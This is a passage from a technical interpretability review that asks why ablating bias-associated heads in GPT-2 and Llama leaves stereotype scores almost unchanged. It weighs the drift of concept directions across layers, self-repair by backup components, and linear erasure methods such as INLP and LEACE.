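Skip connections run within a single token position. In "The Hispanic is usually ___", they carry the vector for "Hispanic" through the layers above that word. But GPT-2 predicts "dirty" or "clean" at the position of "usually", where the embedding is the same whichever group the sentence names. Only attention heads can bring information about the group to that position. Skip connections alone could make GPT-2 more likely to write "dirty" after "usually", but only by the same amount for every group.

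The embedding probe's 73% accuracy does not solve this problem. Its input included "dirty" or "clean", which GPT-2 has not yet processed when it assigns that word a probability. At that point the two sentences of a fill-in pair have identical activations, so no direction can separate them. Whatever the probe detects at the filled-in word can affect only the probabilities of the words that follow.

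We can avoid this by restating the hypothesis with v as the difference between the output vectors for "dirty" and "clean", and measuring the stream at "usually". Ignoring the final normalisation, the stream's projection onto v is then proportional to the gap between the two logits, and each component's share of the projection is its direct effect on the preference.

*BiasEdit* (2025), which traces gender and race bias through GPT-2 Medium, fits this restated version. The words that indicate a social group had the most effect in the early layers, which supports the idea that bias starts low in the network. The token just before the stereotyped term was strongly associated with bias in the upper layers, which suggests that heads in the layers between had moved the information to that position.

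### How long a direction lasts

A skip connection preserves a vector exactly, but the model may not keep using the same direction for the same concept. Some evidence suggests that it often does, at least between nearby layers. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in adjacent layers and found that a considerable number pass through to the next layer. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which most residual-stream features stayed relatively unchanged across layers.

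*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) tests this more directly on Google's Gemma-2-9B. Adding the vector of a layer-28 feature to the stream at earlier layers steered the model about as strongly as adding it at layer 28, so the skip connections carried it forward. However, the features most similar to it in other layers grew less similar with distance and steered less strongly. By the paper's estimate, the pattern forms and affects the output mainly between layers 26 and 29.

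In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single autoencoder on residual stream activations from every layer. They expected features to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones. Activations in adjacent layers were similar, especially in larger models, but on any one token, many features were active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. Transforming each layer's activations beforehand to make their coordinates more similar did not clearly make features stay active across more layers.

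Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, used a crosscoder, an autoencoder that reads and rebuilds several layers at once, to let each feature have a different direction in each layer. In an 18-layer model, most directions were much more stable than chance but still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature stayed strong. Lindsey and colleagues infer that skip connections do not simply relay these features. Feed-forward layers seem to pass many of them on in a different direction.

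The same note offers some support for the idea that many components share a signal. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that superposition may also extend across layers, with neighbouring layers acting almost in parallel and each computing part of a feature. Removing one layer's part would then leave the rest. They describe the work as preliminary, and note that a feature could also grow gradually because one layer creates it and the next amplifies it. *fmxcoders*, which proposes a modified crosscoder, gives another reason for caution. In standard crosscoders, a feature's weights may spread evenly over many layers even though only one or two of them effectively drive its activation.

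### Turning or adding?

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) measured how much the directions of 17 concepts, including sentiment, formality and deception, drift across the layers of 29 models. A concept's direction at each layer is the average activation for sentences that express it minus the average for sentences that do not. Henry divided the layers into regions around the peaks in separation between the two groups, then took the cosine between the directions at the start and end of each region. A cosine of 1 means the direction did not change, and 0 means the two directions are at right angles. The average cosine was 0.285, and GPT-2 had the lowest of any model, at 0.103.

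Noise probably explains little of this. Estimates from separate halves of the same data had an average cosine similarity of 0.970 in seven models. But that check used the layers with the clearest separation, and the start of a region is noisier. The averages also depend on where the method sets the region's boundaries, since a wider region leaves more room for change. None of the 17 concepts is a social stereotype.

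The old signal can still be present when the cosine is low. If the early difference between two groups is (3, 0) and later layers add (0, 9), the result is (3, 9). Its cosine with the original is only 0.32, although the 3 is still there. When later layers erase nothing and add only at right angles to the early difference, the early part's share of the projection onto the late direction equals the square of the cosine. That share is about 8% for Henry's average and about 1% for GPT-2.

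If bias directions behave similarly, the early signal could survive as D'Souza proposes and still contribute very little to what a late layer holds. The half share that the worked example gives the embedding would then be much too high.

Henry also deleted concept directions from the stream at the layers just after each region, or at the final layer if the region ended there. In the cases where this reduced the separation at the final layer, it removed 66.3% of it on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. Part of the signal therefore lay along other directions or came back in later layers. In GPT-2, deletion increased the separation for 12 of the 17 concepts.

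*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) reports a more orderly kind of drift in models with GPT-2 Small's dimensions, trained from scratch. From one layer to the next, the concept directions turned together by about 29°. A single rotation, fitted without using the concepts, predicted their new arrangement with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming that nothing had moved. At that rate, a direction estimated in one layer soon stops matching the concept's direction in later layers. If each turn were in an unrelated plane, the cosine between the original and current directions would fall to about 0.45 after six layers.

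Stable probe accuracy, which D'Souza cites as a sign that the signal persists, can hide such changes because each layer's probe is free to find its own direction. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) shows the same problem by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning. Probes stayed predictive even at layers where training had rotated the direction they relied on.

### Does the output read the direction?

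Even a signal that reaches the top of the network may have little effect on the next word. In Oskin's models, almost all of the final answer's logit came directly from the last few feed-forward layers, with about a third from the last one. Attention and the token embedding contributed essentially nothing directly. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) likewise finds that a model's middle layers represent words in directions far from the ones it uses at the output, and that these directions approach the output ones only in the last layers.

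If the same holds for stereotypes, the split in the worked example would be closer to 0, 0 and 6.0 than to 3.0, 2.0 and 1.0. Zeroing heads would then have almost no direct effect, but a small total effect would still need another explanation. However, Oskin measured contributions to the model's top answer, not to the gap between two plausible words, so heads that add little to the logit of "she" might still matter for its lead over "he". Also, only five of nine training runs produced usable models.

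A probe can also find social information that does not affect the output. *It's How You Ask* (2026) studied messages signed with male or female names. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a larger relative of the Llama model in the thesis, a linear probe identified the gender of the name with up to 71.7% accuracy, but the names had no effect on the model's responses. Probes on the token embeddings did no better than chance, so probes could read the gender only after the model had processed the input.

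Whether a direction affects the output can also depend on the task. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added risk-seeking directions to the residual streams of four models. Directions built from personality descriptions changed answers to risk questionnaires in 31 of 40 tests, but did not change behaviour in any of 40 tests with card and balloon games. A direction that separates stereotyped from anti-stereotyped text might similarly affect how a model judges a sentence without affecting which word it is more likely to write.

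### Telling the explanations apart

The pathway hypothesis has at least three alternative explanations. Later layers may compensate for the ablation (self-repair), the probe may have picked coordinates that carry little besides word cues, or the output may hardly depend on the probed direction. Researchers could distinguish these explanations with three measurements after estimating a stable v, or a separate v for each layer.

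| Explanation | Share of the projection in the zeroed coordinates | Other components after ablation | Effect on preference of removing v at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway hypothesis | Small, but above a matched random control | Roughly unchanged | Large |
| Self-repair | Possibly large | Change so as to restore the projection | Large |
| Wrong coordinates | No larger than the control | Roughly unchanged | Large, if v comes from the model's own preferences |
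| Unread direction | Any size | Roughly unchanged | Small |

These explanations can overlap. For example, the probe's coordinates may be poor in a model whose bias is also spread over many components. Removing v from every layer can damage other information that lies along it, so this test needs a random direction for comparison and a check on general language ability.

A graded ablation would test the pathway hypothesis more directly. Researchers would rank heads, feed-forward layers and embeddings by their measured contribution to the projection, not by their value to a probe, and ablate larger and larger sets. If the hypothesis is right and later layers change little in response, the stereotype's average log-probability lead should fall roughly in line with the share of the projection removed. Replacing an embedding with an average over matched words would be safer than zeroing it, because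 zeroing would also delete the word's identity.

Training a new probe after the ablation is a weaker test. If the new probe succeeds, information about stereotypes has survived somewhere in the activations, which all four explanations allow.

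## Self-repair after heads are removed

According to D'Souza's pathway hypothesis, the components that remain after ablation work as before and carry enough of the bias to sustain it. If self-repair occurs instead, later components compensate for the loss, so the stereotype score (SS) could barely move even if the ablated heads mattered a great deal. The main evidence for self-repair comes from studies of names, facts and ordinary text, so we can only infer that it applies to bias.

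### Backup heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across self-repair while tracing how GPT-2 Small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the wrong one across 100,000 such sentences.

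Three heads in the upper layers, the name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This kept the grammar and removed the information about which name to choose. These heads had the largest positive direct effects in the model, yet the correct name's lead fell by only 5%.

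When Wang and colleagues measured direct effects again in the ablated model, other heads had begun to push the output towards "Mary". They called the eight strongest of these heads backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers. The other four varied, and one of them mostly attended to the wrong name and copied it. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, which favours a model that can work without some of its parts.

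### Whole layers

*The Hydra Effect* found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind that was trained without dropout. The 1,209 prompts called for facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. The experiment ablated whole attention and feed-forward layers, one at a time, by replacing each layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. It then tracked the logit of the intact model's most probable token.

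The study measured compensation by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. For example, if an ablated layer had contributed 2.0 to the logit and later layers then contributed 1.4 more than before, they restored 70% of the loss. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, at roughly 70%. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the lost contribution and the compensation explained 92% of the variance.

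The Hydra effect is named after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, but the compensation did not always come from attention heads. They contributed more of it when the ablated layer was early. When layer 23 was ablated, nearly all of it came from feed-forward layers that normally lower the top token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation.

### Single heads on ordinary text

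A whole layer is a large thing to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated individual heads on ordinary text. Their main example was Pythia-1B, an open model, on a million tokens of its training data. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded the logit of the correct next token. Their measure is

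self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in that logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit. Ablating it changes its direct effect by −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model made up 60% of the loss. For stereotypes, one would use the lead of "dirty" over "clean" in place of a single logit.

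Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in several model families, including GPT-2 and Llama. The repair was usually incomplete and very uneven. The same head could be almost fully repaired on one token and hardly at all on the next, and ablating a helpful head sometimes raised the correct logit. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relation to the change in the output.

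### How later components offset a loss

In one mechanism, a later head does the work of the removed head, as the backup name movers do. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components read a draft answer from the residual stream and correct whatever error remains. A later head would then copy the name only if no earlier head had done so. As evidence, they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names. They also mention heads that did not seem to be repaired, such as those that attend to the previous token, so the idea probably doesn't hold for every task.

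Compensation can also occur without any new support for the answer. Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Together they contribute 0.3. If we remove the head, the later component stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, describe a head in GPT-2 Small that works this way. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". On the indirect-object task, McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and compared the contribution of each later head before and after. If these are x and y, a head's share of the repair is

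share = (y − x) / (sum of y − x over all later heads)

This head and one other suppressing head together accounted for 39%, and backup heads supplied much of the rest.

Single neurons can do the same. Rushing and Nanda removed one head from Llama-7B and found that, in over 40% of the cases they examined, a single neuron in the last feed-forward layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. The neurons involved changed with the text. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of tokens. A search for one fixed set of "repair neurons" is therefore unlikely to succeed.

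The remaining mechanism needs no later head or neuron. The divisor in the final normalisation, S, grows with the length of the residual stream. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything left counts for more. For a head in the last layer of a model where nothing else can react, Rushing and Nanda derive

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

If a logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5 to it and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% rescaling makes up 0.19 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

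How often the divisor shrinks depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head had the most effect, the divisor shrank 100% of the time under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resampling. D'Souza used zero ablation, so some rescaling is likely.

However, rescaling at the final normalisation cannot explain an unchanged SS. It multiplies the logits of "dirty" and "clean" by the same factor, apart from a fixed offset that GPT-2 adds afterwards. If "dirty" leads by 0.4 and the ablated heads contributed 0.5 to that lead, the new lead is 1.02 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.102. The preference flips, as it would without the rescaling. Normalisation earlier in the network is harder to rule out, because it changes the input to later layers.

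### A reaction or a fixed response?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair does not switch on idle components when something breaks, as terms like "backup" suggest. They studied how four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues gradually moved each neuron's activation from its value on one statement towards its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how the contributions of later components changed.

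The position on this scale is λ, where 1 is the normal activation, 0 is the midpoint, which carries no information about the answer, and −1 is a complete swap. A component that switched on after damage would contribute nothing extra until λ fell below some threshold. What Ahmad and colleagues found was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

where E is a later component's contribution to the verdict, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the altered neurons, and γ is a fixed slope. If "own" is 0 and γ is −1, the component pushes against the verdict with a strength of 1 in the normal model and stops pushing at the midpoint. Ablation seems to call up help, but it has only released a brake.

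Of 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues chose components that write words related to truth and falsity, which probably affects this ratio. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed a line, all with negative slopes. Renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked in the true-or-false task. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's estimate, because swapping an activation doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm the way deleting it does.

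Whether the response is a reaction or a fixed coupling, an ordinary ablation understates what the removed component contributed. But the scale also exposes a problem with zeroing. Setting an activation to v corresponds to

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint of the two normal values and Δ is the second value minus the first. Suppose a coordinate is 2.0 when a sentence names one group and 2.2 when it names another. The midpoint is 2.1, and zeroing the coordinate on the first sentence gives λ = 2 × 2.1 / 0.2 = 21. Replacing it with 2.1 would have removed the difference between the groups. Zeroing removes the difference too, but it also pushes the activation far outside the range from −1 to 1 in which Ahmad and colleagues established their law.

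Components also counteract each other without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2.

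If this kind of correction caused the ablation paradox, Llama's bias should be harder to remove than GPT-2's. D'Souza's results on fill-in sentences slightly suggest the opposite, but the shifts in both models were so small that they are weak evidence against this explanation.

### The frozen-downstream test

An ordinary ablation cannot separate self-repair from a signal that was simply carried past the ablated heads, because both leave the output nearly unchanged. To separate them, researchers can ablate the same heads twice:

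1. Run the intact model and store the output of every component, along with the normalisation factors.
2. Ablate the heads, let everything after them recompute, and record the output.
3. Ablate the heads again, but hold every later component and normalisation factor at its stored value.

In the last run nothing can compensate, so the output loses the heads' full direct effect. Suppose the stereotyped word leads by 3.0 in the intact model and by 2.9 after an ordinary ablation. The third run tells the two explanations apart:

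| Explanation | Direct effect of the ablated heads | Lead after ordinary ablation | Lead with later components frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal carried past | 0.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Self-repair | 1.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, applied a selective version of this test to GPT-2 Small's backup heads. On their prompts, removing the three name movers reduced the correct name's lead from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Also holding the backups at their original outputs reduced the lead by a further 0.57. That drop is about half the increase in the backups' direct contribution, perhaps because other components responded in turn, but it shows that their response helped sustain the behaviour.

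As a control, Gong and colleagues removed different trios of heads, which did similar damage. Their method no longer picked out the known backups, so these heads were not responding to damage in general. In another control, they held the normalisation factors fixed, and the backups' importance still grew about 80% as much, so rescaling played only a minor part in this case.

The measured effect of a head depends on which components a researcher freezes. *HydraHead* (2026), which uses the test to select attention heads for a more efficient model, freezes later attention outputs and lets feed-forward layers respond. Wang and colleagues did much the same. This method includes the effects that pass through the feed-forward layers, but it would miss most of the compensation that *The Hydra Effect* found at layer 23.

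Freezing everything has the opposite drawback, because it also blocks the effects of heads that work through later ones. An example is a head that writes at "Hispanic" in "The Hispanic is usually ___". With all later heads frozen, ablating this head doesn't change the prediction, however much the head matters. For such heads, freezing one suspected backup component at a time is more informative. If freezing the component after the ablation lowers the stereotype's lead further, the component was compensating. If the lead rises, the ablation had disrupted the component's normal function.

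### Could self-repair explain the paradox?

No published study appears to test self-repair on social bias. The closest work ablates heads that seem responsible for bias and measures the change in output. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, compares zeroing whole heads with removing a small bias subspace from them. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) compares ablating such heads with ablating random heads from the same layers. These output changes are total effects, so they cannot show whether other parts of the model compensated for the ablated heads.

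Some known self-repair mechanisms do not transfer easily to StereoSet. Name movers and their backups copy a word from earlier in the text, and copy suppression lowers the logit of a word that has already appeared. Neither "dirty" nor "clean" appears in "The Hispanic is usually ___", so these mechanisms do not apply directly. Neurons that suppress a likely next word seem a better candidate, because the word need not have appeared earlier. They might weaken the stereotype in the intact model and stop doing so when the heads that promote it are removed. But they might also respond equally to both words, which would leave the preference unchanged.

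The size of the effect is also a difficulty for the self-repair explanation. If D'Souza's ablation lowered every stereotype's lead by the same amount, the SS on fill-in sentences implies that GPT-2's average lead fell by less than 1%. If later components restored 70% of the loss, as in the middle layers of the Chinchilla model, the zeroed coordinates carried only about 3% of the lead. For the coordinates to have carried half of it, later components would have had to restore 98% of the loss. Compensation can be nearly complete on a narrow task, as with the name movers, but Rushing and Nanda found it much less reliable on ordinary text. These figures do not apply if the ablation shrank all the leads in proportion.

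## Deleting the probe's direction and refitting the probe

Under both self-repair and the pathway hypothesis, bias can survive the removal of heads because other components can still write along the bias direction. Directional ablation avoids this problem at the layer where researchers apply it, since it removes the whole projection onto that direction. If the model's behaviour still doesn't change, this doesn't show that the model never used the attribute, because a probe's direction is only one way to decode an attribute, and deleting it may leave the attribute just as easy to decode in another way.

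### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, dealt with this by deleting directions until no linear probe worked. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, which is the set of vectors that its weights multiply to zero. With two classes, this is an ordinary directional ablation and removes one dimension.
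3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and delete its direction too.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so the steps combine into one projection that removes them all.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to GloVe word embeddings, which have one fixed vector per word. They used the most male-associated words, the most female-associated words and neutral words, 7,500 of each. Before INLP, a linear classifier separated the male-associated words from the female-associated ones with 100% accuracy, as expected, because the words had been chosen by their position along the direction from "she" to "he". After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%. A classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, so most of the information had survived in a nonlinear form. D'Souza's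 probe was also nonlinear, so it might still have worked after INLP.

### When one direction is enough

*LEACE* (2023) proves that linear erasure is complete, meaning no linear classifier can achieve a lower convex loss than a constant guess, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Cross-entropy, which researchers usually minimise when they train a probe, is one such loss. A linear classifier's average convex loss on a class is never lower than its loss on that class's mean. If all the classes share a mean, the classifier can do no better than give every input the same answer.

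With two classes, deleting the direction between their means is therefore enough. Suppose the means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the second coordinate is much noisier than the first. A trained classifier relies mainly on the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves means of (0, 1) and (0, −1), so a new classifier can still tell the classes apart. Deleting the direction (1, 1) moves both means to (0, 0). INLP can take dozens of rounds because each round deletes the direction of the classifier's weights, which rarely points straight from one mean to the other. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference in means hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the rest of the embedding less.

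The method in *LEACE*, also called LEACE, equalises the means with the smallest possible average change to the activations. For two classes, its formula reduces to

x' = x − s(x)·δ, with s(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where δ is the difference between the class means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Plain directional ablation uses x·δ to decide how much of δ to subtract. LEACE uses s(x), which takes account of how noisy each coordinate is and how the coordinates vary together.

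One of the paper's experiments tested bias directly by erasing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, which a separate classifier used to predict each person's profession. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap between men and women in how often it recognised their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the experimenters retrained the classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158. This may be because men's and women's representations can have the same mean over the whole dataset but different means within a profession. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that even when gender is hidden across the whole dataset, a classifier can still recover it among nurses alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore adds a constraint that applies within each category of the task.

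### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test whether a model needs a property that a probe can decode. They erased one grammatical property at a time from BERT's final layer, then measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted an equal number of random directions.

The main finding was that probe accuracy did not predict how much a property mattered. A probe was 85% accurate at identifying whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for guessing the most common answer. Erasing this information left word prediction accuracy at 94.2%, compared with 94.0% originally. A probe for broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, reached 92%, and erasing that information reduced word prediction accuracy to 61.9%, compared with 89.7% after erasing random directions. Across all six properties, the rank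 correlation between probe accuracy and importance was close to zero. Six points are too few to rule out a real correlation, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence.

In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, while erasing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. Phrase boundaries therefore seem to matter a little, but far less than a probe score of 85% might suggest.

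This resembles the ablation paradox. But Elazar and colleagues, unlike D'Souza, checked that new linear probes did no better than guessing, so the unchanged behaviour they saw cannot be due to a leftover copy that a linear probe would find.

Erasing a property at one layer does not keep it out of later layers. Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, then trained new probes on the layers above. Those probes lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Later layers can rebuild the linear signal from nonlinear traces, so a test at a single layer may miss a property that the model recovers and uses later.

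### The refit check

Many studies delete only the direction of a single probe and treat a small drop in performance as a sign that the model does not need the information. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested whether the deletion removes the information by training a new probe on the resulting activations and checking whether it could still read it.

Jiang trained small four-layer networks on three tasks that require keeping track of a changing state. In parity, the network must tell whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In S₃, it must find the combined result of a series of reorderings of three objects, which has six possible answers. In Dyck, it must tell how deeply a sequence of brackets is nested. The networks were transformers, two kinds of recurrent network (LSTM and GRU), and two versions of Mamba, an alternative to transformers that updates a running state instead of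 using attention. Jiang did four training runs for each of the 15 combinations of task and architecture.

After one deletion, new probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 runs. In the first layer of the transformer trained on Dyck, accuracy was 1.000 both before the deletion and after refitting. In Mamba's last layer on Parity, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. Accuracy also recovered when Jiang deleted every direction used by a probe with more than two classes.

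To illustrate this, Jiang imagines a layer that stores a binary value y twice:

h = (y, y)

If the probe uses the first coordinate, deleting that coordinate leaves h' = (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can use the second coordinate. The model's performance collapses if it uses the first copy, even though the information is still there in the second, and stays the same if it uses the second.

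A large drop therefore shows that the model depended on one copy, and a small drop shows only that it did not depend on that copy alone. Jiang found both patterns. On Dyck, deleting one direction cost the transformer about a third of its accuracy, while a new probe did as well as before. On Parity and S₃, the loss was at most 4.9%. (An appendix gives single-direction losses on Parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, and the paper does not reconcile these with the lower figure.)

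The example h = (y, y) also shows that the problem is the choice of direction. Deleting the direction (1, 1) instead gives (0, 0), which erases both copies. By the condition in *LEACE*, one well-chosen direction is enough for any binary attribute, so Jiang's objection applies to deleting a probe's direction but not to every single-direction ablation.

*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) had already described this redundancy problem and proposed randomly hiding some of the probe's inputs during training (dropout), which encourages the probe to use every copy of the information. D'Souza's probe also used dropout, but on its hidden units, which does not stop it from relying on a few of its inputs.

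A small loss can also come from the way researchers calculate the direction. Jiang trained probes on standardised activations, in which every coordinate has the same spread. Converting a probe's weights back to the original scale divides each weight by the coordinate's spread, so coordinates that barely vary can dominate the direction. In a larger Mamba model trained on Parity, the activations varied no more along the resulting direction than along a random one. Deleting it caused a loss of 0.02%, but we can't infer from this whether the model uses parity.

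### Deleting the whole subspace

Jiang then used INLP to delete up to 100 of the 128 dimensions in a layer. The loss is relative to chance:

relative loss = (original accuracy − accuracy after deletion) / (original accuracy − chance)

If a model falls from 100% to 60% on a task where guessing gives 50%, for example, the relative loss is 0.8. On Parity and S₃, it was between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting equally many random directions cost at most 0.039. These are some of the results:

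| Task and model | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Relative loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 0.656 (0.500) | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.512 (0.500) | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 (0.500) | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.859 (0.500) | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| S₃, transformer | 96 | 0.194 (0.167) | 0.968 | 0.039 |
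| Dyck, transformer | 100 | 0.314 (0.091) | 0.932 | 0.586 |

Jiang concludes that the models do depend on the information and that the near-zero losses came from the method. The comparison with random directions supports this, but the evidence is weaker than the size of the losses suggests.

The erasure was often incomplete. New probes remained well above chance in about half of the ten combinations. In the LSTM on Parity, a new probe still reached 86% after 100 deletions, yet the model lost nearly all its ability to do the task. By Jiang's own argument, this loss cannot establish that the model needs the information, because the information is still there.

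For most architectures on Parity and S₃, Jiang deleted the directions from the last layer, where the probe predicts the same label the model is about to output. Only a normalisation step and the output layer follow, so if no linear classifier can find the answer in the activations, the output layer will usually fail too. It is much harder to show that a language model needs gender in a middle layer to choose a word.

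Dyck is more informative because the answer becomes decodable before the last layer, with three layers remaining in the transformer and one or two in the other networks. But deleting 100 random directions also did serious damage there, so deleting 32 gives a fairer comparison. The transformer then lost 0.83 when the probe's directions were deleted, against 0.04 for random directions. The two Mamba models lost 0.56 and 0.67, again with little damage from random directions. The results for the recurrent networks were less clear, because the LSTM lost 0.28 and the GRU 0.14 when random directions were deleted.

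The Dyck transformer also comes close to the arrangement that D'Souza proposes for bias. The four heads in its first layer attended to brackets almost identically. Jiang infers that they all contribute to a shared representation of depth, so the model needs that representation but doesn't need any single head. This inference rests on attention patterns rather than on ablating each head, but it illustrates how a model could tolerate losing a head and still fail when the directions its heads share are removed.

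### A run in which erasure did no harm

In one Mamba run on Parity, INLP had to remove only 23 directions to bring a new probe's accuracy down to 51.4%, but the model solved the task as well as before. This was the only run in the main experiment where erasure brought a new probe to chance without reducing the model's performance.

The final normalisation might explain this, because it is nonlinear and could make the answer linearly decodable again. Alternatively, a fixed output layer might succeed where a newly trained probe fails. Suppose that, along some direction, even inputs have the value −1 nine times out of ten and 9 otherwise, while odd inputs have 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both means are 0, so the best linear probe under a convex loss is a constant guess. Yet a rule that answers "odd" for every positive value and "even" for every negative one is right 90% of the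 time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the related point that a linear score can still be informative when the class means are equal, if we judge it by how it ranks pairs of examples.

Even after complete linear erasure, the model may still be able to use the information. A nonlinear probe would be a useful further check, but not a conclusive one. Jiang cites work in which an erasure method blocked one type of nonlinear classifier but not others.

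### The most readable layer and the most fragile one

Jiang also fine-tuned three pretrained models on the same kinds of task and deleted the probe's direction at each layer in turn. On Dyck, the layer where the probe was most accurate was never the one where the deletion did the most damage:

| Model | Layer with the best probe | Loss there | Most fragile layer | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
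| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

The mismatch is clearest in Mamba. Between layers 19 and 23, the loss almost disappeared while the probe's accuracy rose to 99%. In Pythia-160M, the probe's accuracy was already close to its maximum from layer 6 onwards, so tiny differences determine which layer is its peak. The losses also varied between runs, by about 19 points for Pythia-160M and 23 for Pythia-410M. On Parity and S₃, the loss and the probe's accuracy peaked at the same layer in Pythia-160M, though the losses there were small.

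Elazar and colleagues used full INLP erasure and found a similar mismatch in BERT. When they hid the word, part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and in layer 12, although probes could decode it accurately only towards the end of the network. A researcher who looks for bias at the layer with the best probe may therefore intervene at the wrong layer.

Deleting the larger subspace was harder in the pretrained models. Even after 256 of 768 directions were deleted, new probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. On Parity, the relative loss averaged 0.71 for Pythia-160M and 0.89 for Mamba-130M, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 when random directions were deleted. Jiang treats 0.71 and 0.89 as lower bounds on the loss from complete erasure. They are lower bounds on the loss from deleting still more directions, but not necessarily on the loss from removing parity alone, because some of the 256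 directions may carry other information the model needs.

### What else disappears

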